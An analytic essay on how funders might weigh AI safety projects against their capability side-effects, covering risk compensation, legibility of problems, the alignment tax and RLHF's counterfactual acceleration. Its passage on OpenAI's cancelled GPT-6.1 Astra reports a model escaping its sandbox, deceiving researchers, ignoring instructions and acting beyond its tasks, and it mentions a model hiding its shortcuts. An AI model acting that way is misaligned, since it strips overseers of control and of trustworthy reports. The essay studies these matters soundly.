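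### What the correlations leave open

The top of the table looks bad for oversight research, because researchers have used both QuALITY and GPQA to test oversight methods. Ren and colleagues conclude that many of these methods are repackaged ways of improving capability. This goes further than their evidence, because they measured how well models answer the questions, while an oversight experiment can measure how well a weaker judge does with help. In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges became much more accurate without becoming any more capable. The correlation is a good reason to distrust a team that reports only that its trained model answers more GPQA questions correctly, but a much weaker reason to distrust an improvement in accuracy when the judge itself has not changed.

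Ren and colleagues don't think holding the model fixed is enough, because researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite work on image classifiers, where early measures accounted for capability but later studies moved away from them.

A more basic objection is that a property can follow capability and still matter for safety. A model that knows more medicine gives less dangerous advice, even if medical knowledge correlates closely with capability. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if more capable models will have the property anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is reasonable as long as the property arrives in time. Suppose systems become dangerous at a capabilities score of 6 but reliably understand their instructions only at 8. Somebody would still need to make systems understand their instructions sooner,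 even if understanding correlated nearly perfectly with capability.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero.

The correlations also depend on which models the researchers chose. Theirs ranged from very small to fairly large, and a wide range usually strengthens a correlation. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill better among all adults than among professionals. Correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI measured something separate from capability in earlier models, and they advise rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so a funder today should ask for the figures on current ones.

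The funder can use current figures to correct the team's 10-point gain. Suppose that, among today's models, each extra point of capabilities score goes with 6 more points on the safety benchmark, and that the oversight tool raised the model's capabilities score by 1. That capability increase would be expected to add 6 points, so the tool's own contribution is about 4. The correction can also work in a project's favour. If capability usually makes models *more* sycophantic, a method that holds sycophancy steady while capability rises deserves credit for preventing an increase, even though the sycophancy score hasn't changed.

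### When developers use up the gain

Even the remaining 4 points may not last, because of risk compensation, in which people respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk, cancelling some or all of the gain. In the classic example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect, by making some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

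He built a simple model to find out when the effect is large. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab sees this and chooses how much capability, C, to deploy. The chance that no catastrophe follows is

P = e^(−C/S)

so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If there is a catastrophe, the lab gets 0. If there isn't, the lab gets C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its expected value is therefore

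e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the prize by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving to enjoy it by a proportion 1/S. The lab does best where the two are equal, which gives C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it deploys nothing.) Putting this back into the first formula gives the chance of survival once the lab has chosen:

P = e^(k/S − 1)

The sign of k decides what safety work achieves. Suppose outsiders double S from 20 to 40.

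| Value of k | Capability before and after | Survival before | If capability stayed the same | After the lab responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 → 50 | 22% | 47% | 29% |
| 0 | 20 → 40 | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 → 30 | 61% | 78% | 47% |

The lab partly offsets the safety work in the top row and fully offsets it in the middle row. In the bottom row, survival ends up 14 points lower than if nobody had done the safety work.

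Doubling S lets the lab deploy twice the capability at the same risk, so Trammell compares safety work to a cut in the price of capability. A lab with k at 0 deploys exactly twice as much. A lab with k at 10 had been holding back because it had something to lose, and it now deploys three times as much. That is reasonable for the lab, whose own expected value rises from about 12 to about 19. But the risk of catastrophe also rises, so a funder who cares only about avoiding catastrophe is worse off.

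The bottom row is also the usual case, since few people think life without AI would be as bad as extinction. Trammell uses flying to make the result more intuitive. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would board one, and fewer people would die in crashes. The first safety improvements increased deaths by making flying common.

Later improvements did make flying safer per trip, and the model needs one change to reproduce this. So far it has assumed that the lab always gains by deploying more capability. In practice, the gains from taking more risk eventually become small. A pilot who ignored safety altogether would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Suppose the lab with k at 10 gains nothing from capability beyond 15. As S rises from 20 to 25, the lab reaches this limit and survival falls from 61% to 55%. After that the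 lab has no reason to add capability, so survival rises to 69% when S is 40 and 90% when S is 150. The same safety project can therefore lower survival before the lab reaches the limit but raise it afterward.

So it matters a great deal how far developers are holding back. Trammell expects risk compensation to more than cancel a safety gain when life without the technology is better than the catastrophe and developers are using far less capability than they would if safety were no concern. In 2024 he thought the second condition mostly failed for AI, because safety worries weren't restraining anyone much. He expected this to change once systems could offer enormous benefits at serious risk. He gave no estimate of the offset for AI, and he thinks it is only partial in most fields.

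The delay before developers respond also helps, because the risk is lower until they do. But it makes their response easy to miss, since a researcher whose paper came out last month won't yet see what companies do with it.

In several replies to Trammell's post, readers question how well the model fits AI. One objection is that safety researchers and lab staff may want much the same thing but disagree about the danger, in which case k isn't the main difference between them. Another is that much technical safety work shows people how large a risk is, besides making systems safer. If developers agree more closely about the danger, the most optimistic of them is less likely to go ahead alone. An oversight tool that explains its findings could show developers how large a risk is in this way, and so could make them *less* willing to deploy.

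A false safety gain is worse than no gain, because the developer responds to the safety it thinks it has. If the earlier lab with k at 10 relies on a benchmark that mostly measures capability, it might conclude that S has doubled to 40 when S is still 20. It then deploys a capability of 30, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. If the gain had been real, survival would have been 47%.

The model gives researchers more reason to improve the safety of systems that companies would release anyway than to enable the release of systems that companies have held back out of fear. It also gives them more reason to do safety work that is combined with a limit on capability, such as a legal cap. Trammell notes that other considerations can outweigh these reasons. For example, the most powerful systems may be neglected because so much safety work goes to those about to be released.

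### Problems that leaders can see

Trammell treats safety as one quantity, but a developer is more likely to relax over the risks it knows about. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, built an argument on this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and so are unlikely to let anyone deploy a system while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing it.

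Suppose a visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one three, and leaders will deploy as soon as the visible one is solved. Without further funding, both are solved before deployment. If a funder pays to solve the visible problem in two years, leaders deploy a year before anyone has solved the hidden one. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems can have low or even negative value, much like work on capabilities. He considers making a hidden problem visible "almost as good as solving it", because leaders will then wait for a solution. A research topic can therefore go from helpful to harmful once its advocates have convinced everyone that it matters.

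He gave no examples in the original post because a problem that most readers fail to see would seem unreal to them. He later listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including the concentration of power after AGI, the difficulty of winning a race while taking safety seriously, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research.

The most common reply to Dai's argument is that leaders won't wait for safety problems to be solved before deploying AI. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy despite the problems they can see, solving those problems doesn't speed up deployment, and the safety gain counts in full. Dai answered that his argument still applies to whichever problems do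 hold back deployment. This keeps the argument valid but narrows its scope. Another commenter doubted that any company would delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was poor, so improving that document should be safe by Dai's standard.

Another reply is that problems are often easiest to solve once people can see and test them, so the rule could steer researchers away just as their work becomes productive. Dai himself discusses a point he attributes to Paul Christiano, that solving the visible problem may be a step towards solving the hidden one. For example, researchers might need to align current models with human feedback before they can learn to supervise much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less visible problems that would be better to aim for.

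One sympathetic commenter worried more about methods than about deployment dates, arguing that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. The main example was RLHF. The small training run that Google reported in October 2026 fits this pattern well, since the model wrote less about hacking while a larger share of its shortcuts went unmentioned. The commenter was also suspicious of any argument that a good thing is bad because other people will react badly to it. Dai replied that the argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

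The oversight tool's safety benefit depends largely on whether it reveals problems people hadn't noticed. Dai would welcome it if it let a reviewer discover that a model hides faults in its code, because that makes a hidden problem visible. If it only removes the faults that customers complain about, it removes an obstacle to release without fixing the others.

### Safety that also sells

Usefulness has so far counted against a safety project, but it can also help one. Developers have to adopt a method before it can protect anyone, and they adopt useful methods more readily. The alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in making a system aligned rather than building an unaligned alternative. Adversarial training, for example, has a high tax because it has made image classifiers less accurate and more expensive.

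The alignment tax can outweigh a large difference in effectiveness. Suppose one method would reduce risk by 10 units if every developer used it, but only a tenth of them do because it makes products worse. Another would reduce risk by only 4 units, but nine tenths of developers use it because it improves products. The weaker method then reduces risk by 3.6 units, and the stronger one by 1. If the weaker method also adds 1 unit of capability, which increases risk by c units, its net reduction is 3.6 − c, so it is still better for any c below 2.6.

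Some alignment researchers look for a negative alignment tax, where alignment makes a system perform better. They cite GPT-4, which was more useful and better behaved after training on human feedback. They argue that if companies will build powerful AI no matter what anyone says, the best hope is a safety method that improves performance so much that even a company that cared only about profit would have to use it.

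Critics reply that this confuses the average usefulness of a product with the relative difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems. Suppose a very powerful safe system takes 12 months to build and an equally powerful dangerous one takes 10. A new training method cuts three months from each, so they now take 9 and 7. Developers are delighted with the method, and its tax in the everyday sense is negative. But the dangerous system still takes two months less to build than the safe one, and it can now arrive three months sooner than before.

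RLHF seems to be a method of this kind. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write convincing spam. A developer who told annotators to reward helpfulness and ignore harm would probably get a model that is just as capable. Refusals themselves make a model less useful, but the gain in helpfulness from RLHF hides this loss.

The defenders accept the distinction but say they are looking for methods in which performance and safety can't be separated. If the new method cut three months from the safe system only, that system would take 9 months and the other 10, so even a company that wanted only a powerful system would choose the safe one. Such a method would be very valuable, but RLHF isn't one, and the defenders' belief that many remain to be found is mostly hope. The funder can test a proposal by asking whether a developer could remove the part that makes the system safer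 and still keep the performance gain, in which case the adoption argument is weak.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In Trammell's model, developers hold back when they see danger, and Dai assumes the same. In August 2026, some public evidence appeared that one developer does. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI also pointed to early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under the company's own rules.

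OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month.

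The decision is a counterexample to the claim that leaders never wait. A leading company gave up a launch it had planned and had commercial reasons to want, because its own tests had found problems. But this also means that safety concerns were keeping the capability it released below what it had available, which is the condition Trammell thought mostly absent in 2024. If somebody had given OpenAI a method that got GPT-6.1 Astra past its tests, the model would probably have gone out in October. Evidence of the company's restraint is therefore also a reason to discount the next safety gain a little more.

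We can't tell from one decision how much more capability a company releases when its models are safer. To judge whether the added capability offsets some, all or more than all of the safety gain, we would need to see how much the company releases at different levels of safety, and this case covers only one level. It also concerns only release to the public. A company can still use a shelved model internally, where a model that deceives its overseers may do serious damage.

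The problems in this case were also unusually easy to act on. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had a business reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers that wouldn't bother customers, and no evidence about problems the tests missed. A model that deceived people more skilfully might have passed the tests. The November release also doesn't show whether OpenAI had removed the faults from its next model or only the signs of them.

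A funder could learn more from a longer record. For each release decision, developers could publish the safety results, the standard the model had to meet and the reason for any delay. If standards stayed the same while safety methods improved, and developers released each model as soon as it barely met the standard, that would suggest they were using up most of the gains. If the margin of safety grew from one model to the next, the funder could count more of each gain as lasting. Before paying for the oversight tool, the funder could also ask the developer to state in writing how it would use a better result, and in particular whether it would release anything it now considers too dangerous.

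## Estimating how much a project speeds up AI

To apply the test, the funder also has to estimate a project's counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a level of AI capability arrives because of the project, allowing for others who would have done the same work later. Nobody can observe this directly, since it compares the real world with one in which the project never happened. Estimates for RLHF range from a few days to about four months.

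### From a better model to a number of days

Four guesses are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the funder makes these about the oversight tool:

- Improvement: the tool makes models better by as much as 60 days of ordinary progress would.
- Lead: without the project, somebody else would have found the same technique 180 days later.
- Spread: during those 180 days, half of the leading developers use it.
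- Investment: better products raise worldwide spending on AI by 2% for the same 180 days.

The first guess was that the tool speeds up AI by 60 days. That head start matters only if dangerous AI arrives within 180 days, because after that developers would have had the technique anyway and the world without the project catches up. If the funder thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive on any day of the next five years, the chance that it arrives within those 180 days is 180/1,825, or about 10%.

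head start = improvement × chance that dangerous AI arrives during the lead × spread

head start = 60 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 3 days

Two other effects last after the lead ends, because the money is already spent and the research is already done. The first is extra investment, which speeds up progress less than proportionally because the best ideas and people already have funding. If 2% more spending makes progress two thirds of 1% faster, 180 days of that extra spending bring AI forward by 1.2 days.

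Second, better models help AI researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Finding those gains takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of the researchers' speed. A tool that made researchers 6% faster would speed up algorithmic progress by about 3% (√1.06 ≈ 1.03). *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress, so the overall pace would rise by about 2%. With half of the developers affected for 180 days, that adds 180 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.8 days.

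The total is 3 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 6 days.

The estimated speedup grows with the lead. If nobody else would have found the technique for three years, the project speeds up AI by about 36 days, and if a competitor was a month behind, by one day. The funder should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating the lead, which is unfortunately the guess with the least data behind it. Asking researchers at other organisations what they are working on is probably the best way to start.

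The improvement is easier to measure, but small-scale tests can understate it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help more as training runs get larger. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that tested its method only on small models could therefore report in good faith that the effect on capabilities was negligible, even if it would be large at greater scale.

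### Christiano's estimate for RLHF

When OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF in 2017, few people expected dangerous AI within a year or two, so the head start it gave AI development mattered very little. People have instead debated RLHF's lasting effects.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that work. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might eventually fail. He wanted a working version that people could study and improve on. Debate and recursive reward modelling needed the same machinery as RLHF.

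He gave several reasons to think the acceleration was small. RLHF wasn't yet important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, somebody else became more certain to develop it. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought that holding RLHF back would create a capability overhang, meaning abilities that nobody had yet drawn out of existing models.

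The first two reasons reinforce each other. The improvement was small while the lead was long, and the lead would have been short by the time the improvement was large, so the product of the two stays small.

In a footnote he added long after the post, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that he had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. The guess covers only his own contribution, including his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, so it doesn't estimate the effect of RLHF as a whole.

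He also conceded that most of the work meant to build on RLHF didn't go well with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have spent those years on something else and picked up RLHF when others developed it. Developing a method early speeds up AI just as much when safety researchers can't use it yet.

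### The ten-billion-dollar reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, replied that ChatGPT alone was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that others were about to develop RLHF, since no lab focused on capabilities had built its own system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

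Christiano answered that ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He preferred to ask about "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time", which is the right question if the lead is what matters.

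He also found $10 billion implausible because so many other things affected investment, such as the existence of OpenAI and decisions by Google's leaders. If each of these got credit on that scale, the total would be far more than the investment there was to explain. But a later commenter in the thread pointed out that separate effects can be larger than this suggests. When causes are independent, the squares of their typical effects add up to the square of the typical total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, it could have 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

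Habryka then explained his calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that about half of it could vary from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. That left $50 billion to $125 billion. $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. He now accepted an increase of 2% to 5%, and thought it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. (If progress speeds up by a third as much as investment, as in the funder's estimate, a one-year increase brings AGI forward by 2.4 to 6.1 days.) Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the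 new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

Another commenter thought the totals were inflated and that the major companies would find it hard to spend more than about $50 billion combined in 2023. If they spent $50 billion, an extra $10 billion would be harder to believe, but it would also be a 20% increase and matter far more.

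By this point the two men differed by a factor of four to eight about ChatGPT. They still disagreed much more about RLHF.

| | Delay from not releasing ChatGPT | Share of the effect due to RLHF | Acceleration through ChatGPT due to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks | At least half | At least 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks | Small (a tenth, for illustration) | About 1–3 days |

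Christiano never gave a figure for the share, but any small share gives a result close to his original estimate of a few days. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a chatbot trained another way would have done nearly as well, which is an empirical question about machine learning.

### Evidence on what RLHF added

OpenAI had already come close to running the experiment. One version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The next, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. Christiano cited comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Commenters who had used the models disagreed, and one found ChatGPT obviously better at dialogue on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions, which could explain some of the difference. And because the older model had also learned from human ratings,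 the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback.

Habryka thought a better test was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released for its search engine Bing in February 2023. It behaved badly enough that he called it "economically unviable". The pseudonymous researcher Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, chatbots like it needed RLHF to be viable products. But another commenter argued that Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney also read web pages, which ChatGPT did not do at the time, and users could fill those pages with provocations. The episode still counts somewhat in Habryka's favour, mainly because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares more about its worst answers than its average ones.

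Later training methods give mixed support. Direct preference optimisation (2023) needs no reward model, so the full RLHF procedure was less essential than it had looked. But it is derived from RLHF's objective and still trains on human preferences. Developers have kept paying for those preferences, which is hard to explain if imitation works nearly as well.

Measurements of AI progress since then can test the larger claims about investment. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster around April 2024. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the slower period before the acceleration. If it had brought AI forward by 16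 weeks in the 17 months between its release and April 2024, progress would have been about a fifth faster than otherwise, which might not show up in the data. Investment also takes time to become chips and trained models, so some of the 2024 acceleration may be due to investment that ChatGPT attracted. The index is evidence against the view that ChatGPT transformed the pace of research at once, but it can't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka.

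Christiano thought the stronger criticism of safety researchers was that some of them had helped train large language models. Those researchers were advancing capabilities on purpose, so this was not a capabilities externality.

### Grading the steps of an argument

People also credit safety research other than RLHF with advancing AI. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that serve both ends, calls RLHF the most prominent example and also includes interpretability, scalable oversight and process supervision, which means grading each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. The list is partly an advertisement to capabilities researchers, and one attraction it mentions is that such work can help companies launch products.

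Process supervision is the most important case because reasoning models made such a large difference. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which the list cites, OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone. Process supervision was appealing for safety because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

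Figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, give an idea of the improvement. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 149 with a slightly lower loss. Anthropic's own models gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025. At that rate, the step from GPT-4o to o1 equaled about a year of progress.

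If safety research had caused half of that, its contribution would be about three times the 60 days that the funder assumed for the oversight tool. The two projects were at the same company, and several researchers worked on both, so some influence is likely. But reasoning models don't need graded steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a strong reasoning model, R1, that it had trained mainly by checking final answers against simple rules. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried grading the steps without success. R1 makes it doubtful that reasoning models depended on process supervision, but it doesn't show when they would have appeared without OpenAI, because DeepSeek already knew that o1 worked.

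Reasoning models also show how slowly a technique can spread. In a November 2026 addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale training on reasoning, a year apart. If so, the funder's guess that half of the leading developers would adopt the tool within 180 days may be too high, at least for a technique that takes a lot of engineering.

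### Verifiers and network designs

In 2024, OpenAI published work on prover-verifier training, in which a strong model, the prover, learned to write solutions to school math problems that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. In some rounds, the prover instead tried to get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. People found the resulting solutions easier to check, but the prover solved fewer problems correctly than when it was trained only to be correct.

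The following year, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a model that grades other models' answers during training, and some readers linked it to this work. The evidence for the link is mostly that the two methods are similar. OpenAI had trained models to check mathematics answers as early as 2021, so it didn't need the safety project to get the idea. The new part in 2024 was making solutions readable, which made the model somewhat less accurate and is what a product team has least reason to copy.

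Interpretability has a better-documented case. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) proposed an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. It used small tests based on interpretability research, such as checking whether a network can recall what followed a word the last time it appeared. Earlier alternatives did badly on these tests, so the researchers added parts to fix the problem. This is the route to better designs that Olah had in mind, in which people improve a network because they understand what it lacks.

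Many safety researchers think none of this interpretability work has measurably improved leading models. In early 2023, people who held this view could not name a state-of-the-art model that owed its accuracy to interpretability. That seems right for the models of that time, which were nearly all ordinary transformers. The claim is harder to check now because leading companies keep their designs secret, so outsiders would probably not hear about it if an interpretability project did help one of them.

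| Claimed transfer | Evidence that the later gain was large | Evidence that safety work contributed | Evidence that it came much sooner as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF to chatbots | Strong | Strong | Disputed |
| Process supervision to reasoning models | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Prover-verifier training to OpenAI's verifiers | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Interpretability to network designs | Weak | Strong for one design | Weak |

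Counterfactual acceleration depends on the right-hand column, which is the weakest. That column is also the hardest to fill, because other people stop looking for an idea once a team publishes it.

### A leaked technique in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to OpenAI's proposal that labs use such figures to decide when to slow down. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single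 run. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need a great deal of it.

If algorithms now account for most progress, a leaked technique may give a competitor most of what it lacked. When progress came mostly from larger training runs, the competitor would still have needed the hardware. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models, so a developer with a good enough technique could also match a frontier model's capabilities while staying below the threshold.

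The LessWrong user backslashN was more pessimistic in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), arguing that some plans for international agreements fail if small computing clusters are enough to use the algorithms people publish. Those plans would let people publish algorithms freely because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest ones may well have used more.

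Companies think their techniques would help competitors. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said the cuts were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep secrets, so the cuts are only modest evidence about how dangerous it would be to share the information.

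The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggest that algorithmic progress can be very important in total while most single ideas contribute little. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period. Better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient, and even that smaller gain came from many changes combined. The experiments were tiny by the standards of leading companies, so they may understate techniques that help only at large scale.

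AI research by AI systems lowers the estimate because it shortens the lead. If automated researchers try many more ideas, they may soon find a technique that the funder declined to pay for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

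How much sooner depends on what limits the search. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling research labour alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its computing power to keep its faster researchers busy, so AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic is getting the boost from reasoning training that OpenAI got earlier, which would make AI's share of the acceleration even smaller. If either is right, competitors that are short of computing power won't rediscover the funder's technique as quickly as METR's figures suggest.

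The funder can use these changes to update the earlier estimate of a 3-day head start. If dangerous AI now seems equally likely to arrive on any day of the next two years instead of five, the chance that it arrives during the lead rises from 10% to 25%, and the head start rises to about 7 days. If AI research also halves the lead to 90 days, the head start falls to just under 4 days. If progress is also twice as fast, an improvement that used to be worth 60 days is worth 30, and the head start drops below 2 days. If the technique improves models twice as much as the funder had assumed, the head start returns to nearly 4 days.

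The funder can also influence how far the results spread. A team can publish how well its overseers caught mistakes, and what kinds they missed, without publishing the method for training a model on the overseers' judgements. Other safety researchers would then lose access to the method, so the funder should ask a team to withhold it only where it is the part competitors would want.

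## Pricing the time lost: the objection that such research accelerates AGI

The funder estimated that the oversight tool would bring AI forward by about six days. To finish the test, the funder has to decide how much weight to give those days, and some people in AI safety would give them so much that almost no project could pass.

### Conjecture's case against speeding up AI

Conjecture, an AI safety company, makes this objection forcefully in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe should consider it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI. It compares doing so to stealing, which most people accept is occasionally necessary but expect a very good reason for. Conjecture wants the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming.

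One argument for this objection is that early gains compound. Progress in a technology often looks exponential until the approach reaches its limits, so a small advance now could bring the first lethal AI significantly closer. Another is that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. Conjecture compares each advance made before anyone has solved alignment to rolling a die whose odds get worse as models improve.

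It also questions the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same work. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. If every alignment researcher used the excuse, the small accelerations from their work would add up.

The worry that small accelerations add up is a good one. Suppose two safety teams have found the same technique, and no company would find it for another 180 days. Each team can truthfully say that if it kept quiet, the other would publish tomorrow. Judged separately, each team brings the technique forward by one day, but together they bring it forward by 180. A funder who supports both teams should therefore assess them as one project. The benefits of safety research also add up, though. If each of a hundred projects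 does more good than harm after the funder corrects for such overlaps, the hundred together do too.

Conjecture's last argument is that people are quicker to find reasons for advancing capabilities than reasons against it, because investors, journals and the public reward capabilities far more than alignment, and that any group can go ahead without asking the others. One commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind described very different pressures there, such as discomfort about contributing to a danger and disapproval from peers. Both accounts may be accurate, since product and safety teams at the same company can have quite different incentives.

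In the comments, Conjecture explained that its main concern was people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify this as helping alignment. The oversight tool is a milder case because nobody is proposing it to advance capabilities, though everyone involved can see that it will.

### What compounding does to a one-month jump

Suppose AI capability doubles every year:

capability after t years = starting level × 2^t

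If capability doubles every year, a month of progress raises it by about 5.9%. A project that produces that gain overnight makes every later level of capability arrive one month sooner. A level 1,000 times today's, for example, would have arrived in just under ten years and now arrives a month before that. The absolute gain compounds, because capability stays 5.9% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the rest of the field would always have needed only one more month to make up the difference.

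Conjecture's graph appears to show a small early gain bringing lethal AI much closer. Commenters on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out that the "small" gain equals a third to a half of the time remaining. For lethal AI to arrive in 10 years instead of 15, somebody would have to make five years of progress at once.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and gave another example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and investment compounds at 20% a year, the difference after ten years will be far more than $2 billion (about $12 billion). But if total investment started at $100 billion, it will have grown to about $620 billion, so the extra money is still 2% of the total and still puts investment about 40 days ahead of schedule.

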